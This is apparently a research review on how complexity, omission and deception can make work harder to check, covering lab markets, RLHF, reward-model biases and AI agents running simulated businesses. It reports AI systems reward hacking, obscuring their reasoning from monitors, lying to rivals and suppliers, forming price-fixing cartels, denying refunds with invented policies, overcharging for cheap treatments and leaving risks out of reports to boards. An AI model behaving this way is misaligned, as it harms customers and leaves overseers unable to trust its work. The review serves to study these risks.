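When buyers valued the extras at more than they cost to make, complexity persisted and sellers kept about a third of the gains. Phones with more extras were usually better for buyers, who therefore had little reason to avoid complex phones. But sellers tended to put the worst extras at the end of the list, and in roughly 40 percent of cases buyers looked at less than 60 percent of a phone's extras.

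A coding agent's work may be closer to this second case, because longer changes often do more. An engineer who avoided long changes would lose useful features, but if she stops reading one early, she may miss the worst parts. Buyers in Fehr and Wu's experiment did much better when the software showed them each phone's overall value, and prices then fell quickly to cost. The software could show this because the experimenters had set the values, but nobody can give the engineer a comparable figure for a piece of code.

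Complexity can also make a bad option more attractive when it obscures only that option's drawbacks. In an experiment without sellers, Kalayci asked people to choose a loan and then one of its repayment plans. One loan offered the most money but had unfavourable repayments. When he made only that loan's repayments hard to work out, more people chose it, and participants earned 5 percent less than when all the loans were simple.

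### What participants had to discover

Many sellers and senders worked out that complexity would help them, though the experimenters had not told them so. But they did not have to invent the strategy, because each had a control for complexity and few other decisions to make. In the CFPB's and Jin and colleagues' experiments, they also took turns doing the sums themselves. The results show that people readily use such a control when it earns them more, but not how often they would think of using complexity if they weren't given one. A coding agent always has something like this control, because it decides how long its changes are and how to organise them.

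Senders with a 1 gave a report of five numbers or fewer 15 percent of the time, even though this reduced their expected earnings. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that these senders thought giving a short report was the right thing to do.

A CFPB buyer who overpaid by 55 tokens lost only ten cents, so buyers might check a mortgage more carefully. But the CFPB's participants were better with numbers than the groups in the studies that developed its numeracy tests, so other people might make more mistakes.

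The complexity in these tasks was also unusually easy to overcome. With a calculator, participants in the CFPB's markets could have worked through it within seconds, but no equivalent tool exists for an ambiguous contract or a badly organised program. Reviewers outside the laboratory can, however, run tests, ask questions or get help.

Finally, sellers in these markets had little reputation to protect. The CFPB's software put participants into new markets every round, and Fehr and Wu's buyers could not tell which seller had offered which phone in earlier rounds. Sellers could therefore confuse a buyer without losing her future business.

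## Language models trained on human approval: a disputed experiment

The sellers in the laboratory markets had to notice that complexity was profitable before they could use it. Training a language model doesn't require this step, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raters tend to approve of.

### How complexity can spread through training

Idealised RLHF multiplies the probability of every answer a model might give to a question by e^(t × r), where r is the answer's reward. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number t measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and it is larger when developers set a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model.

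Any measurable trait of the answers, such as their length, then follows a simple rule. As t increases, the trait's average changes at the rate

d(average trait)/dt = Cov(trait, reward),

where the covariance is over the answers that the model gives at that point. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to score higher, negative if they tend to score lower, and zero if the trait and the reward don't vary together.

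Suppose that half of a model's answers are complex and that the learned reward is 0.2 higher for them than for the others. In the standard reward model, a difference of 0.2 means that raters pick the complex answer in only 55 percent of comparisons. The share of complex answers still rises to 73 percent at t = 5 and 88 percent at t = 10.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows or intends. Complexity increases as long as more complex answers tend to get more approval, which may happen for an innocent reason. For example, thorough answers are often longer, and raters may like them for being thorough. The covariance is the same whether raters approve of complex answers because those answers are better or because their mistakes are harder to find. An increase in complexity during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers have become too complex to check.

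In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They took factual questions and added a hint from the user that pointed to a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

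They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where they had found that agreement earned a higher reward, and less often on the others.

However, the average gap is a reliable guide only when training is gentle. Suppose nine in ten complex answers beat a plain answer 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is so confusing that it loses 99 percent of the time. Complex answers then score about 0.09 less than plain ones on average, so they become slightly rarer at the start of training. But training soon removes the most confusing answers and keeps the other complex ones, so the share of complex answers rises from 50 percent to 57 percent at t = 1 and 98 percent at t = 10. Raters who reject hopelessly confusing work could therefore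 still end up with a model whose work is nearly always somewhat confusing.

The final share of complex answers also depends on the initial share. If 1 percent of answers were complex at first, a lead of 0.2 would raise the share to only 7 percent at t = 10.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless case of this kind of drift at OpenAI. The company built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward mentioned creatures more often, and so did later models that OpenAI trained on their outputs.

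A developer who watches only the reward may miss such a change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates several settings in which the reward changes in the same way but an accompanying trait changes differently. The paper tracks the trait with the Price equation, which uses the same covariance to describe natural selection.

### Reviewers who approved more wrong programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. Of the experiments discussed here, this one is closest to the case of the engineer and the coding agent, because people reviewed programs and the researchers measured the programs' complexity.

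The programming problems came from a collection called APPS. Each problem has a description and, on average, 34 unit tests. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

The researchers did not have enough human reviews of programs to train a reward model, so they used simple tests as a substitute. In a pilot study, reviewers had mostly checked programs by writing such tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between this reward and reviewers' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different reviewers' judgments.

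Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then reviewed programs that the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which version had written each one. They had 10 minutes per program, could run their own tests on it, and earned more for correct decisions.

The other task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, and 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI systems.

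| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns give the false positive rate on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference between them can't be explained by the trained model failing on different problems. Reviewers put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests.

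The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which are small named parts of a program that a reader can check separately. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of independent paths through a program. For a simple program, it is one more than the number of decision points, such as if-statements and loops.

In one example, the original and trained models both wrote incorrect programs for the same problem. The original model put the main logic in a helper function called "check", where reviewers could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and if-statements with no helper functions. Reviewers resorted to testing this program, and it passed every test they wrote. It passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

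Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model on true correctness. For programming, it earned a reward only if its program passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the weaker reward. Reviewers of its programs became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This suggests that the weak reward caused the extra mistakes, and that further training does not inevitably cause them.

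The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the model trained on human approval. This result is more consistent with a habit that training happened to select than with a plan to mislead, although a detector's failure is weak evidence for either explanation.

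### Missing passages and shortened programs

The paper attributes these results to standard training with innocuous rewards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems in every setting when they reran its code.

In the reading task, the software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the first 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

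The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Training could only make the argument sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

In the programming task, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes saw only part of the problem it had to solve. The software also limited each program to 384 tokens. A program cut off at that limit would probably fail its tests, so the limit may have favoured dense code. This could explain some of the loss of readability, independently of the reviewers.

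Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions.

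With these changes, training on approval raised the model's accuracy on the task from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

A further run used the new model and instructions but cut the passages again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the full passages. But even with cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

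The rerun did not include human reviewers, so it could not show whether the model's remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. This can happen even when a model gives more right answers.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for user feedback, and they consider it a plausible risk for future models. But they argue that this experiment reveals little about how often it happens in standard RLHF, where annotators provide the feedback.

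The original researchers replied that they had meant the rewards to be flawed. They argued that people in a hurry can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage has the same weakness. They added that common training software often shortens long inputs, and that they had never told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The critics point out that the paper doesn't mention that the passage was missing.

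The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Raters do sometimes approve an argument without reading its source, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the source from the model producing them.

### What is left of the complexity finding

The critique weakens the reading results most, and these concern persuasive arguments more than complex ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, which produced the complexity measurements, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text explained most of the effect there.

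It is credible that reviewers approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, because they relied on simple tests and the model had trained on simple tests too. Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment still provides little evidence of strategic complexity, because nobody read the code during training. A computer set the reward by running two tests on the code. If a tangled program and a tidy one both passed, they earned the same reward, so training could not have favoured tangled code for its effect on readers.

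The code could have become more complex for several other reasons. The limit on length may have discouraged helper functions. A model can pass easy tests by adding a separate if-statement for each simple case instead of finding a general solution, and every if-statement raises cyclomatic complexity. The measurements also cover only wrong programs, and a wrong program that passes two tests may need more branches than one that fails immediately, even if training had no other effect on style.

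Whatever its cause, the complexity may still have made it harder for reviewers to judge the code. According to Wen and colleagues, reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, which the model had learned to pass. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of examples and reviewers' comments. To check it directly, researchers could give reviewers incorrect programs that pass the same simple tests, some tangled and some tidy, and compare the approval rates.

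It would also help to know how readable the comparison model's programs were. If training on all the tests produced code that was just as hard to read, the weakness of the two-test reward could not explain the difficulty. A fuller experiment would remove the limit on length and add models rewarded by people who had read the code, some in a hurry and some with time to check it.

### What reward models favour

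A reward model scores the text itself, so it can favour complexity directly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, one at a time. To add jargon, for example, they changed a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

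The researchers compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people. The AI systems preferred the exaggerated version more than 60 percent of the time and disagreed with people in 39 percent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. On average, the exaggerated features correlated with slightly lower approval from people (−0.12) but higher scores from a reward model (+0.36).

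The reward models may have learned this preference for jargon from their training data, even though people did not share it in the controlled test. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 0.18, close to the 0.2 in the example at the start of this section. But those answers also differed in other ways, and the ones with jargon may have been better informed. A reward model can learn from such comparisons to give jargon higher scores, and training can then add jargon to answers that don't need it.

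This differs from the economic models, where a seller gains because buyers are confused. Developers may end up with a model that uses too much jargon even if people dislike needless jargon when they can judge it separately. Better raters would not fully solve the problem if the better answers they compared usually also had more jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs to the training data in which the exaggerated version was worse, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

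Newer reward models do not always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older model was much more likely to choose the right answer when it was padded. Several of the best newer models were less likely to choose it then, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The prediction that approval training always makes answers longer is therefore out of date.

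All five reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer included such a phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Admissions of doubt help an overseer see where to look, so a model that learns to leave them out makes its work harder to check without making it more complex.

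Penalising length can make this worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a modern reward model and subtracted points for every extra token. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

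When a language model can no longer gain reward through one flaw in the reward model, it learns to gain it through another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Something similar happened in the model of two firms, where making different price formats easier to compare led the lesser-known firm to choose a more confusing format. Limiting the length of a coding agent's changes could likewise lead it to leave out the comments and caveats a reviewer needs.

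Developers may not notice the substitution if they test only the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on such a test. Developers need to examine the language model's answers after training, and to measure confidence and accuracy as well as length. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked.

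Training on approval can also reward statements that are hard to check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of its responses earned the top rating from evaluators, a 48 percent increase. In a test based on a marketplace, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims, and made more statements that were true but misleading. Such answers can be short and simple, but they are closer to obfuscation in the broad sense because they give the overseer less that she can check.

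Rewarding readable code is not a simple solution. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, warns that an AI judge's readability score may partly reflect length, and found no study of code that had controlled for this. Rewards from automatic code analysers instead push models towards very short or even empty programs. Adding a reward for correctness helps, but a program can pass the tests by handling each one as a special case and still be very hard to maintain.

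### Newer models and weak checks

Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, far less capable than the coding agents of 2026. Newer models often exploit weaknesses in the tests that score them, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Rogero cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. In 63 percent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

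Reward hacking of this kind rarely needs complexity. Copying a known solution does not make the code harder to read, and an engineer who opens the file can often spot an answer written to fit one test. When a computer checks the work, training rewards code that passes the computer's tests, so confusing code becomes useful only when someone's reading of it affects the reward.

Deliberate obfuscation is more plausible in newer models than it was in Wen and colleagues' models, because there is evidence that newer models reason about what a grader wants. Rogero reports that in one benchmark, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that versions of the model o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training progressed. A model that can work out how to satisfy a flawed test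 might also work out that hurried readers approve work they can't follow. But these studies looked at cheating on tests and siding with graders, not at whether models would exploit a reader's confusion.

It is also unclear whether reward hacking becomes more common as models improve. In two of the comparisons in Rogero's survey, more capable models generally did it more, though some developers' models were exceptions. In a third comparison, more capable models did it less.

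The closest evidence of obfuscation comes from training on the reasoning itself. Developers use AI monitors to read a model's reasoning and flag plans to cheat. According to Rogero, when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to obscure their reasoning while continuing to cheat. Unlike in the programming experiment, the checker reads the text and its verdict affects the reward, so training can favour text that the checker misreads. This makes the model's account of its plans harder to check, but the code it submits may be as readable as before.

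## Language models running businesses for profit

An AI agent that runs a business earns money from customers and doesn't need a rater to approve what it writes. Customers may pay more if they overlook a fee or give up on cancelling an order. An agent told to make a profit could therefore gain from obfuscation, as a bank or a hotel can, if it notices that its customers aren't paying attention. Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market is a direct test of this, because its sellers could choose whether to hide a fee or make it hard to avoid.

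### A car rental with two avoidable charges

Six sellers, each run by a language model, rent out cars. A car costs $80 a day to supply, but sellers list it at about $70 and make up the difference with two charges in a twenty-clause agreement. Renters pay a refuelling charge of up to $15 if they return the car with the tank less than seven-eighths full. They also pay up to $12 for a preselected bundle of extras unless they cancel it online before a deadline. At a list price of $70 and the maximum charges, the seller makes $17 on a renter who pays both charges and loses $10 on one who avoids both.

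In each period, a seller's model receives the seller's accounts and a recommendation from a pricing tool. It then sets the daily rate and the two charges, and places each charge on the listing, in a numbered clause or in an appendix. It can obstruct cancellation by requiring a phone call, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) or a maze of confirmation screens. A seller that shows both charges on the listing and does not obstruct cancellation can display a transparency badge.

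The renters are language models too. Each plans a day of errands and appointments, with instructions that don't mention fees or deadlines. They read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled the extras in time on only 36 percent of rentals. Real customers read terms far less often. A study cited in the paper found that between 0.1 and 1 percent of shoppers opened a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao had planned to disqualify any model that read the terms so often, but they went ahead under a fallback they had also set in advance. Their main results therefore describe customers who know about a charge and fail to avoid it.

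With these renters, an average of 5.6 of the six sellers held the badge, and hardly any obstructed cancellation. Renters valued the badge about as much as a $6.50 discount, so sellers had a good reason to keep it. But even with the badge, renters paid an average of $12.70 a day in the two charges before any assistants arrived, although most sellers disclosed them openly.

When simple programs that never read the terms replaced the renters, sellers obstructed cancellation at about half of the storefronts. The programs did not look for a badge, so sellers no longer lost customers by obstructing cancellation. Sellers could respond this way without knowing anything about their customers' habits, because they could see from their accounts what sold.

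### What happened when renters got assistants

Huang and Xiao then gave half of the 200 renters an AI assistant that could read every seller's small print. Some assistants could only give advice and set reminders, while others could also cancel the extras once the renter had approved the plan. Renters cancelled in time on 93 percent of rentals when the assistant could only advise and remind them, and on 97 percent when it could also cancel. If a seller charged the full $12 for the extras, it would collect about $7.70 per rental from renters without an assistant and 36 cents from renters whose assistant could cancel.

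Under the add-on pricing model, sellers would respond by raising the daily rate for everyone, so people without assistants would pay for other people's savings. For a more detailed forecast, Huang and Xiao first ran the market with simple programs in every role that followed the behaviour they had measured in the language models. They then ran thirty markets with language models. The table gives average amounts per renter per day, for assistants that could cancel.

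| | Forecast | Thirty markets |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for assisted renters on the first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
| Saving for assisted renters after sellers adapted | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Extra spending by unassisted renters | $3.60 | $0.40 |

Sellers recovered about half of their lost fee revenue, all of it by raising the daily rate. They also cut the fees, and charged none in about a fifth of their pricing periods. Unassisted renters paid the higher rate, but the share of their rentals billed for extras fell by 30 percentage points, which roughly offset the increase.

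The estimate for unassisted renters is uncertain. They spent $1.71 a day more in the first ten markets, a small but statistically detectable increase, but 28 cents a day less in the next twenty. Across all thirty, the data are consistent with anything from spending about 60 cents a day less to about $1.30 more, on daily spending of around $100.

Of the $8.70 that assisted renters saved, $3.70 came from avoiding failed bookings rather than from fees. About one in six unassisted renters failed to book a car and had to spend $120 on taxis, whereas renters with assistants nearly always got a car. Huang and Xiao warn that people may fail to book much less often than these models did.

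A seller could have blocked most of the assistants' cancellations by requiring a phone call. When a call was required, renters with assistants cancelled in time on only 13 percent of rentals, so they would have paid for the extras more often than unassisted renters who could cancel online. Sellers rarely required calls in the thirty markets, perhaps because they would have lost the badge. However, an assistant valued the badge at only about $2, so if assistants chose most of the cars, a seller would lose less business by requiring calls and gain more from the cancellations it prevented.

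Sellers may also influence an assistant's choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how marketing cues affect language models that shop for people, and expresses each effect as the price cut that would have changed the model's choices by the same amount. Shopping models also tend to favour the first option listed, so the platform that decides the order has influence too. A seller that can't hide a fee from an assistant might therefore use cues or seek a better position in the list, neither of which makes the contract harder to read.

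### The model behind the counter

The results depended heavily on which model ran the sellers. The main simulation used Gemma-4-31B for the sellers and Qwen3.8-27B for the renters and assistants. A replacement seller model from another family charged no fees in 87 percent of pricing periods. With that model, every seller took the badge and none obstructed cancellation.

The pricing tool calculated the most profitable rate and charges from what each seller's customers had paid. The replacement model mostly followed it, while the original sellers took its advice on fees only about a quarter of the time. According to the paper's calculations, a seller with no fees could have beaten the standard contract even before renters had assistants, so the original sellers may have made a poor business decision by keeping fees. Their model may have been imitating how car-rental firms usually behave.

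In six of the main simulation's markets, Huang and Xiao had the tool set the fees instead of the sellers and changed nothing else. They told the original sellers that the tool's fees would take effect whatever they proposed. The sellers then proposed the tool's fees 99 percent of the time, and the share of pricing periods without fees rose from 19 to 89 percent. The sellers could still hide charges or obstruct cancellation, but they had few charges left to protect. Assisted renters saved about half as much as before because they had fewer fees to avoid.

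The simulation covers only a few model families, and prices were still fluctuating when it ended, so the market may not have settled. It is good evidence that a seller's behaviour can change with the model and with how closely customers look, but weak evidence of how a typical AI seller would treat a typical person.

### Lies, cartels and ignored refunds

Li and colleagues studied a vending-machine simulation in which agents had more freedom, because they could email each other whatever they liked. Usually four agents ran competing machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each started with $500, bought its own stock and set its own prices. The researchers examined 2,583 of the agents' emails from 20 runs with 13 different models.

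A language model sorted the emails into categories, and an ordinary program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they labelled 12.6 percent of the emails misaligned. About 65 percent of those contained a false factual claim, and about 21 percent proposed or hinted at collusion on retail prices. The rest involved manipulation or threats. The true share is probably higher, because in a small check the classifier missed three of the seven emails that one of the researchers had labelled misaligned.

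None of the twelve categories covers messages that are needlessly hard to follow. The closest is manipulation, which includes framing that misleads without being provably false. In the researchers' example, an agent buys cans of Coke for $1 each and offers them for $3 each to a rival whose machine is empty, insisting that this is the rival's only way to restock in time. The message pressures the rival but is clear. If some agents wrote confusing emails, the study would not have counted those emails just for being confusing.

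Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Most were about past payments or deliveries. An agent could check any claim about a payment against its bank records, but in 73 percent of the false payment claims, it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day and still got it wrong. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning before 131 of the emails with false claims, and none contained an explicit plan to deceive. For the other kinds of misaligned email, there was a clear intent to misbehave in 33 of the 87 summaries, mostly by colluding.

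Misleading messages can also look harmless. In another 69 emails, neither the classifier nor the records revealed a problem, but the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. An overseer who read only the emails would have missed the deception, even though the emails weren't especially complex. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed other cases.

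Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung, with Andon Labs, on how agents in the same simulation treated customers. Some agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and some invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Soltes says the misconduct he and Jung observed was deliberate. His conclusion fits the evidence on collusion better than the evidence on false claims about payments, where Li and colleagues could not rule out confusion.

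The refund cases also suggest why an agent might ignore customers rather than confuse them. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so writing a confusing refund policy would have cost more than not replying. Some agents stopped weighing refund requests carefully and began to dismiss most of them, often without review.

### No steady trend between models

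The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 percent for one model to 38.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models sent only a few dozen emails, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Li and colleagues found much larger differences between model versions from the same developer than between developers. They also found no relationship between a model's misconduct and how much money it made when running a vending business alone.

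An agent's next email to a rival was also more likely to be misaligned if that rival had recently sent it a misaligned email, with odds 1.65 times as high. This held when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, so the fact that some agents were worse than others does not fully explain it.

In later tests, the conduct of Anthropic's models improved and then worsened. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deceptive negotiation tactics, but that Claude Fable 5 used them again. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 for a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it did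 so while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. A company would therefore need to test each new version for honest dealing.

### Fewer warnings for the board

A business agent also reports to the people who run the company, and what it leaves out of those reports can matter as much as what it tells customers. In So's 3,600 trials, the paragraph that put profit first made models more dismissive of risks and reduced how often they recommended informing the board by 13.9 percentage points.

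The models acknowledged the risk in their reasoning in more than 99 percent of trials, with or without the profit paragraph. With the paragraph, they used a financial argument to dismiss the risk in 36.1 percent of trials, up from 24.2 percent. They also rated some risks as "low" in severity, which they almost never did without it.

One of the three documents described a factory shift whose near-accident rate was at least 3.5 times that of other shifts. The safety manager attributed the high rate to the shift's good reporting culture. The profit paragraph made the models' assessments only one percentage point more dismissive, but it reduced recommendations to inform the board by 10.5 points. Someone who read the assessments might have noticed little difference, even though the board would have heard about the problem less often.

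Fewer reports to the board are not necessarily worse, because some may have been unnecessary. The documents So chose were ambiguous, and a competent reviewer could reasonably have decided either way. The profit paragraph also warned the models against escalating routine matters, though it warned them equally against missing serious ones. When So listed the costs of both mistakes, reporting fell by less, 8.4 points.

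More reasoning may reduce the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models that the profit paragraph influenced most, became about 20 points more dismissive at its low and default reasoning settings but only 3 points more dismissive at its high setting. Because this result comes from only ten trials per condition, So treats it as preliminary.

This kind of omission makes a report shorter and easier to read. A coding agent under pressure to finish could similarly leave a doubtful case out of its summary, and limiting the summary's length would not help the engineer find that case.

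### Buyers who cannot judge what they need

A seller doesn't need to make its work complex if the buyer already can't judge it. For example, a driver may not know whether her car needs a minor repair or a major one. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers in a market with this problem, using rules from an earlier experiment with people.

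In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a full treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. Each seller set a price for each treatment, and only the sellers knew which treatment a buyer needed.

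The most profitable way to cheat was to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the full one. In markets with a single round, GPT-5.1 always planned to do this when Erlei and Meub told it to maximise its own payoff, and also when they gave it no objective. Telling it to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff of buyer and seller, mostly stopped the cheating.

In the sixteen-round markets, sellers could adjust their prices and buyers could learn from experience. In some, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. In others, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the matching price. The table gives the share of big problems for which sellers chose the cheap treatment. The figures for people come from the earlier experiment.

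| What buyers could see | People | GPT-5.1, no objective | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its payoff | GPT-5.1, told to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Who the seller was | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Which treatment they got | 53% | 100% | 97% | Under 1% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

People cheated less when buyers could see more, but GPT-5.1 hardly changed unless it was instructed to care about the buyer. The comparison is imperfect because the human sellers could also earn something by staying out of the market. The difference is still large, and it shows that a safeguard that works on people may have little effect on AI sellers.

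The buyers were partly responsible, because they looked at how low the prices were and not at what the prices encouraged sellers to do. In single-round markets where buyers could see the treatment, sellers told to maximise their payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the full one. They made 3 on either, so they had nothing to gain by choosing the wrong treatment. Every buyer stayed away, although a buyer who trusted them to choose correctly could expect to earn 3. Sellers with no objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable for them. Every buyer accepted those prices, although a buyer could then expect to earn only 1, less than by staying out.

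The low prices sometimes made up for the cheating. In the sixteen-round markets where buyers saw only prices, buyers facing GPT-5.1 sellers given no objective earned 1.61 per round, compared with 1.21 for the people in the earlier experiment. But buyers earned only 0.87 per round when they could recognise sellers who had been told to maximise their own payoff, and they still kept returning.

A company that chooses coding agents by price would repeat these buyers' mistake. An agent that skips the hard part of a job can charge less than one that does it, and the company would notice only if someone tested the work.

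### Little room for complexity

Most of these agents could not make anything much more complex. The models in So's study filled in a short form, and Erlei and Meub's sellers set two prices and picked a treatment. Huang and Xiao's sellers could move a charge to an appendix or add confirmation screens, but they could not rewrite the agreement. Only the vending agents wrote freely, and nobody measured how hard their messages were to follow. The experiments found little strategic complexity, but these limits make that weak evidence that AI agents would avoid it.

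Lying, omission and obstruction may also be easier for an agent than making its work complex. An agent can invent a supplier's bid in one sentence, while a confusing contract has to mislead the buyer and still be one she will sign. That could change if overseers got better at catching lies, because an agent whose factual claims were all checked automatically could still bury an accurate statement in a long document, as the senders in the laboratory disclosure game did.

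How well complexity works also depends on the reader. The language models acting as renters in Huang and Xiao's study read the terms far more often than people do, and long terms don't bore them. Sellers dealing with such readers might replace long terms with phone-only cancellation or marketing cues. People who review an AI agent's work without help have less time and patience, so complexity might work better on them.

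None of the four studies trained its models on the money they made. Training on profit could reinforce confusing terms even if the model never inferred why customers accepted them.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a setup that researchers could adapt to test for strategic complexity. It uses reinforcement learning to train a seller that deals with three simulated buyers at once. The seller has seven turns of conversation in total to find out what each of three products is worth to each buyer. Researchers could let such a seller write its own terms and train separate versions on attentive and inattentive buyers. If the version trained on inattentive buyers wrote longer or more complicated terms than the other version for the same products and charges, that would be evidence of strategic complexity.

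## Software written by AI agents and reviewed by people

Coding agents submit their work to people, whereas the simulated businesses dealt mostly with other AI models. The agents submit enough work that researchers can compare thousands of their changes with human programmers' changes to the same projects.

### What a reviewer checks

A programmer or agent who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the change would add and remove and explains its purpose. The project's automatic tests run on the new version. A reviewer can then comment, ask for changes, approve or refuse. If the change is accepted, someone with permission merges it into the program.

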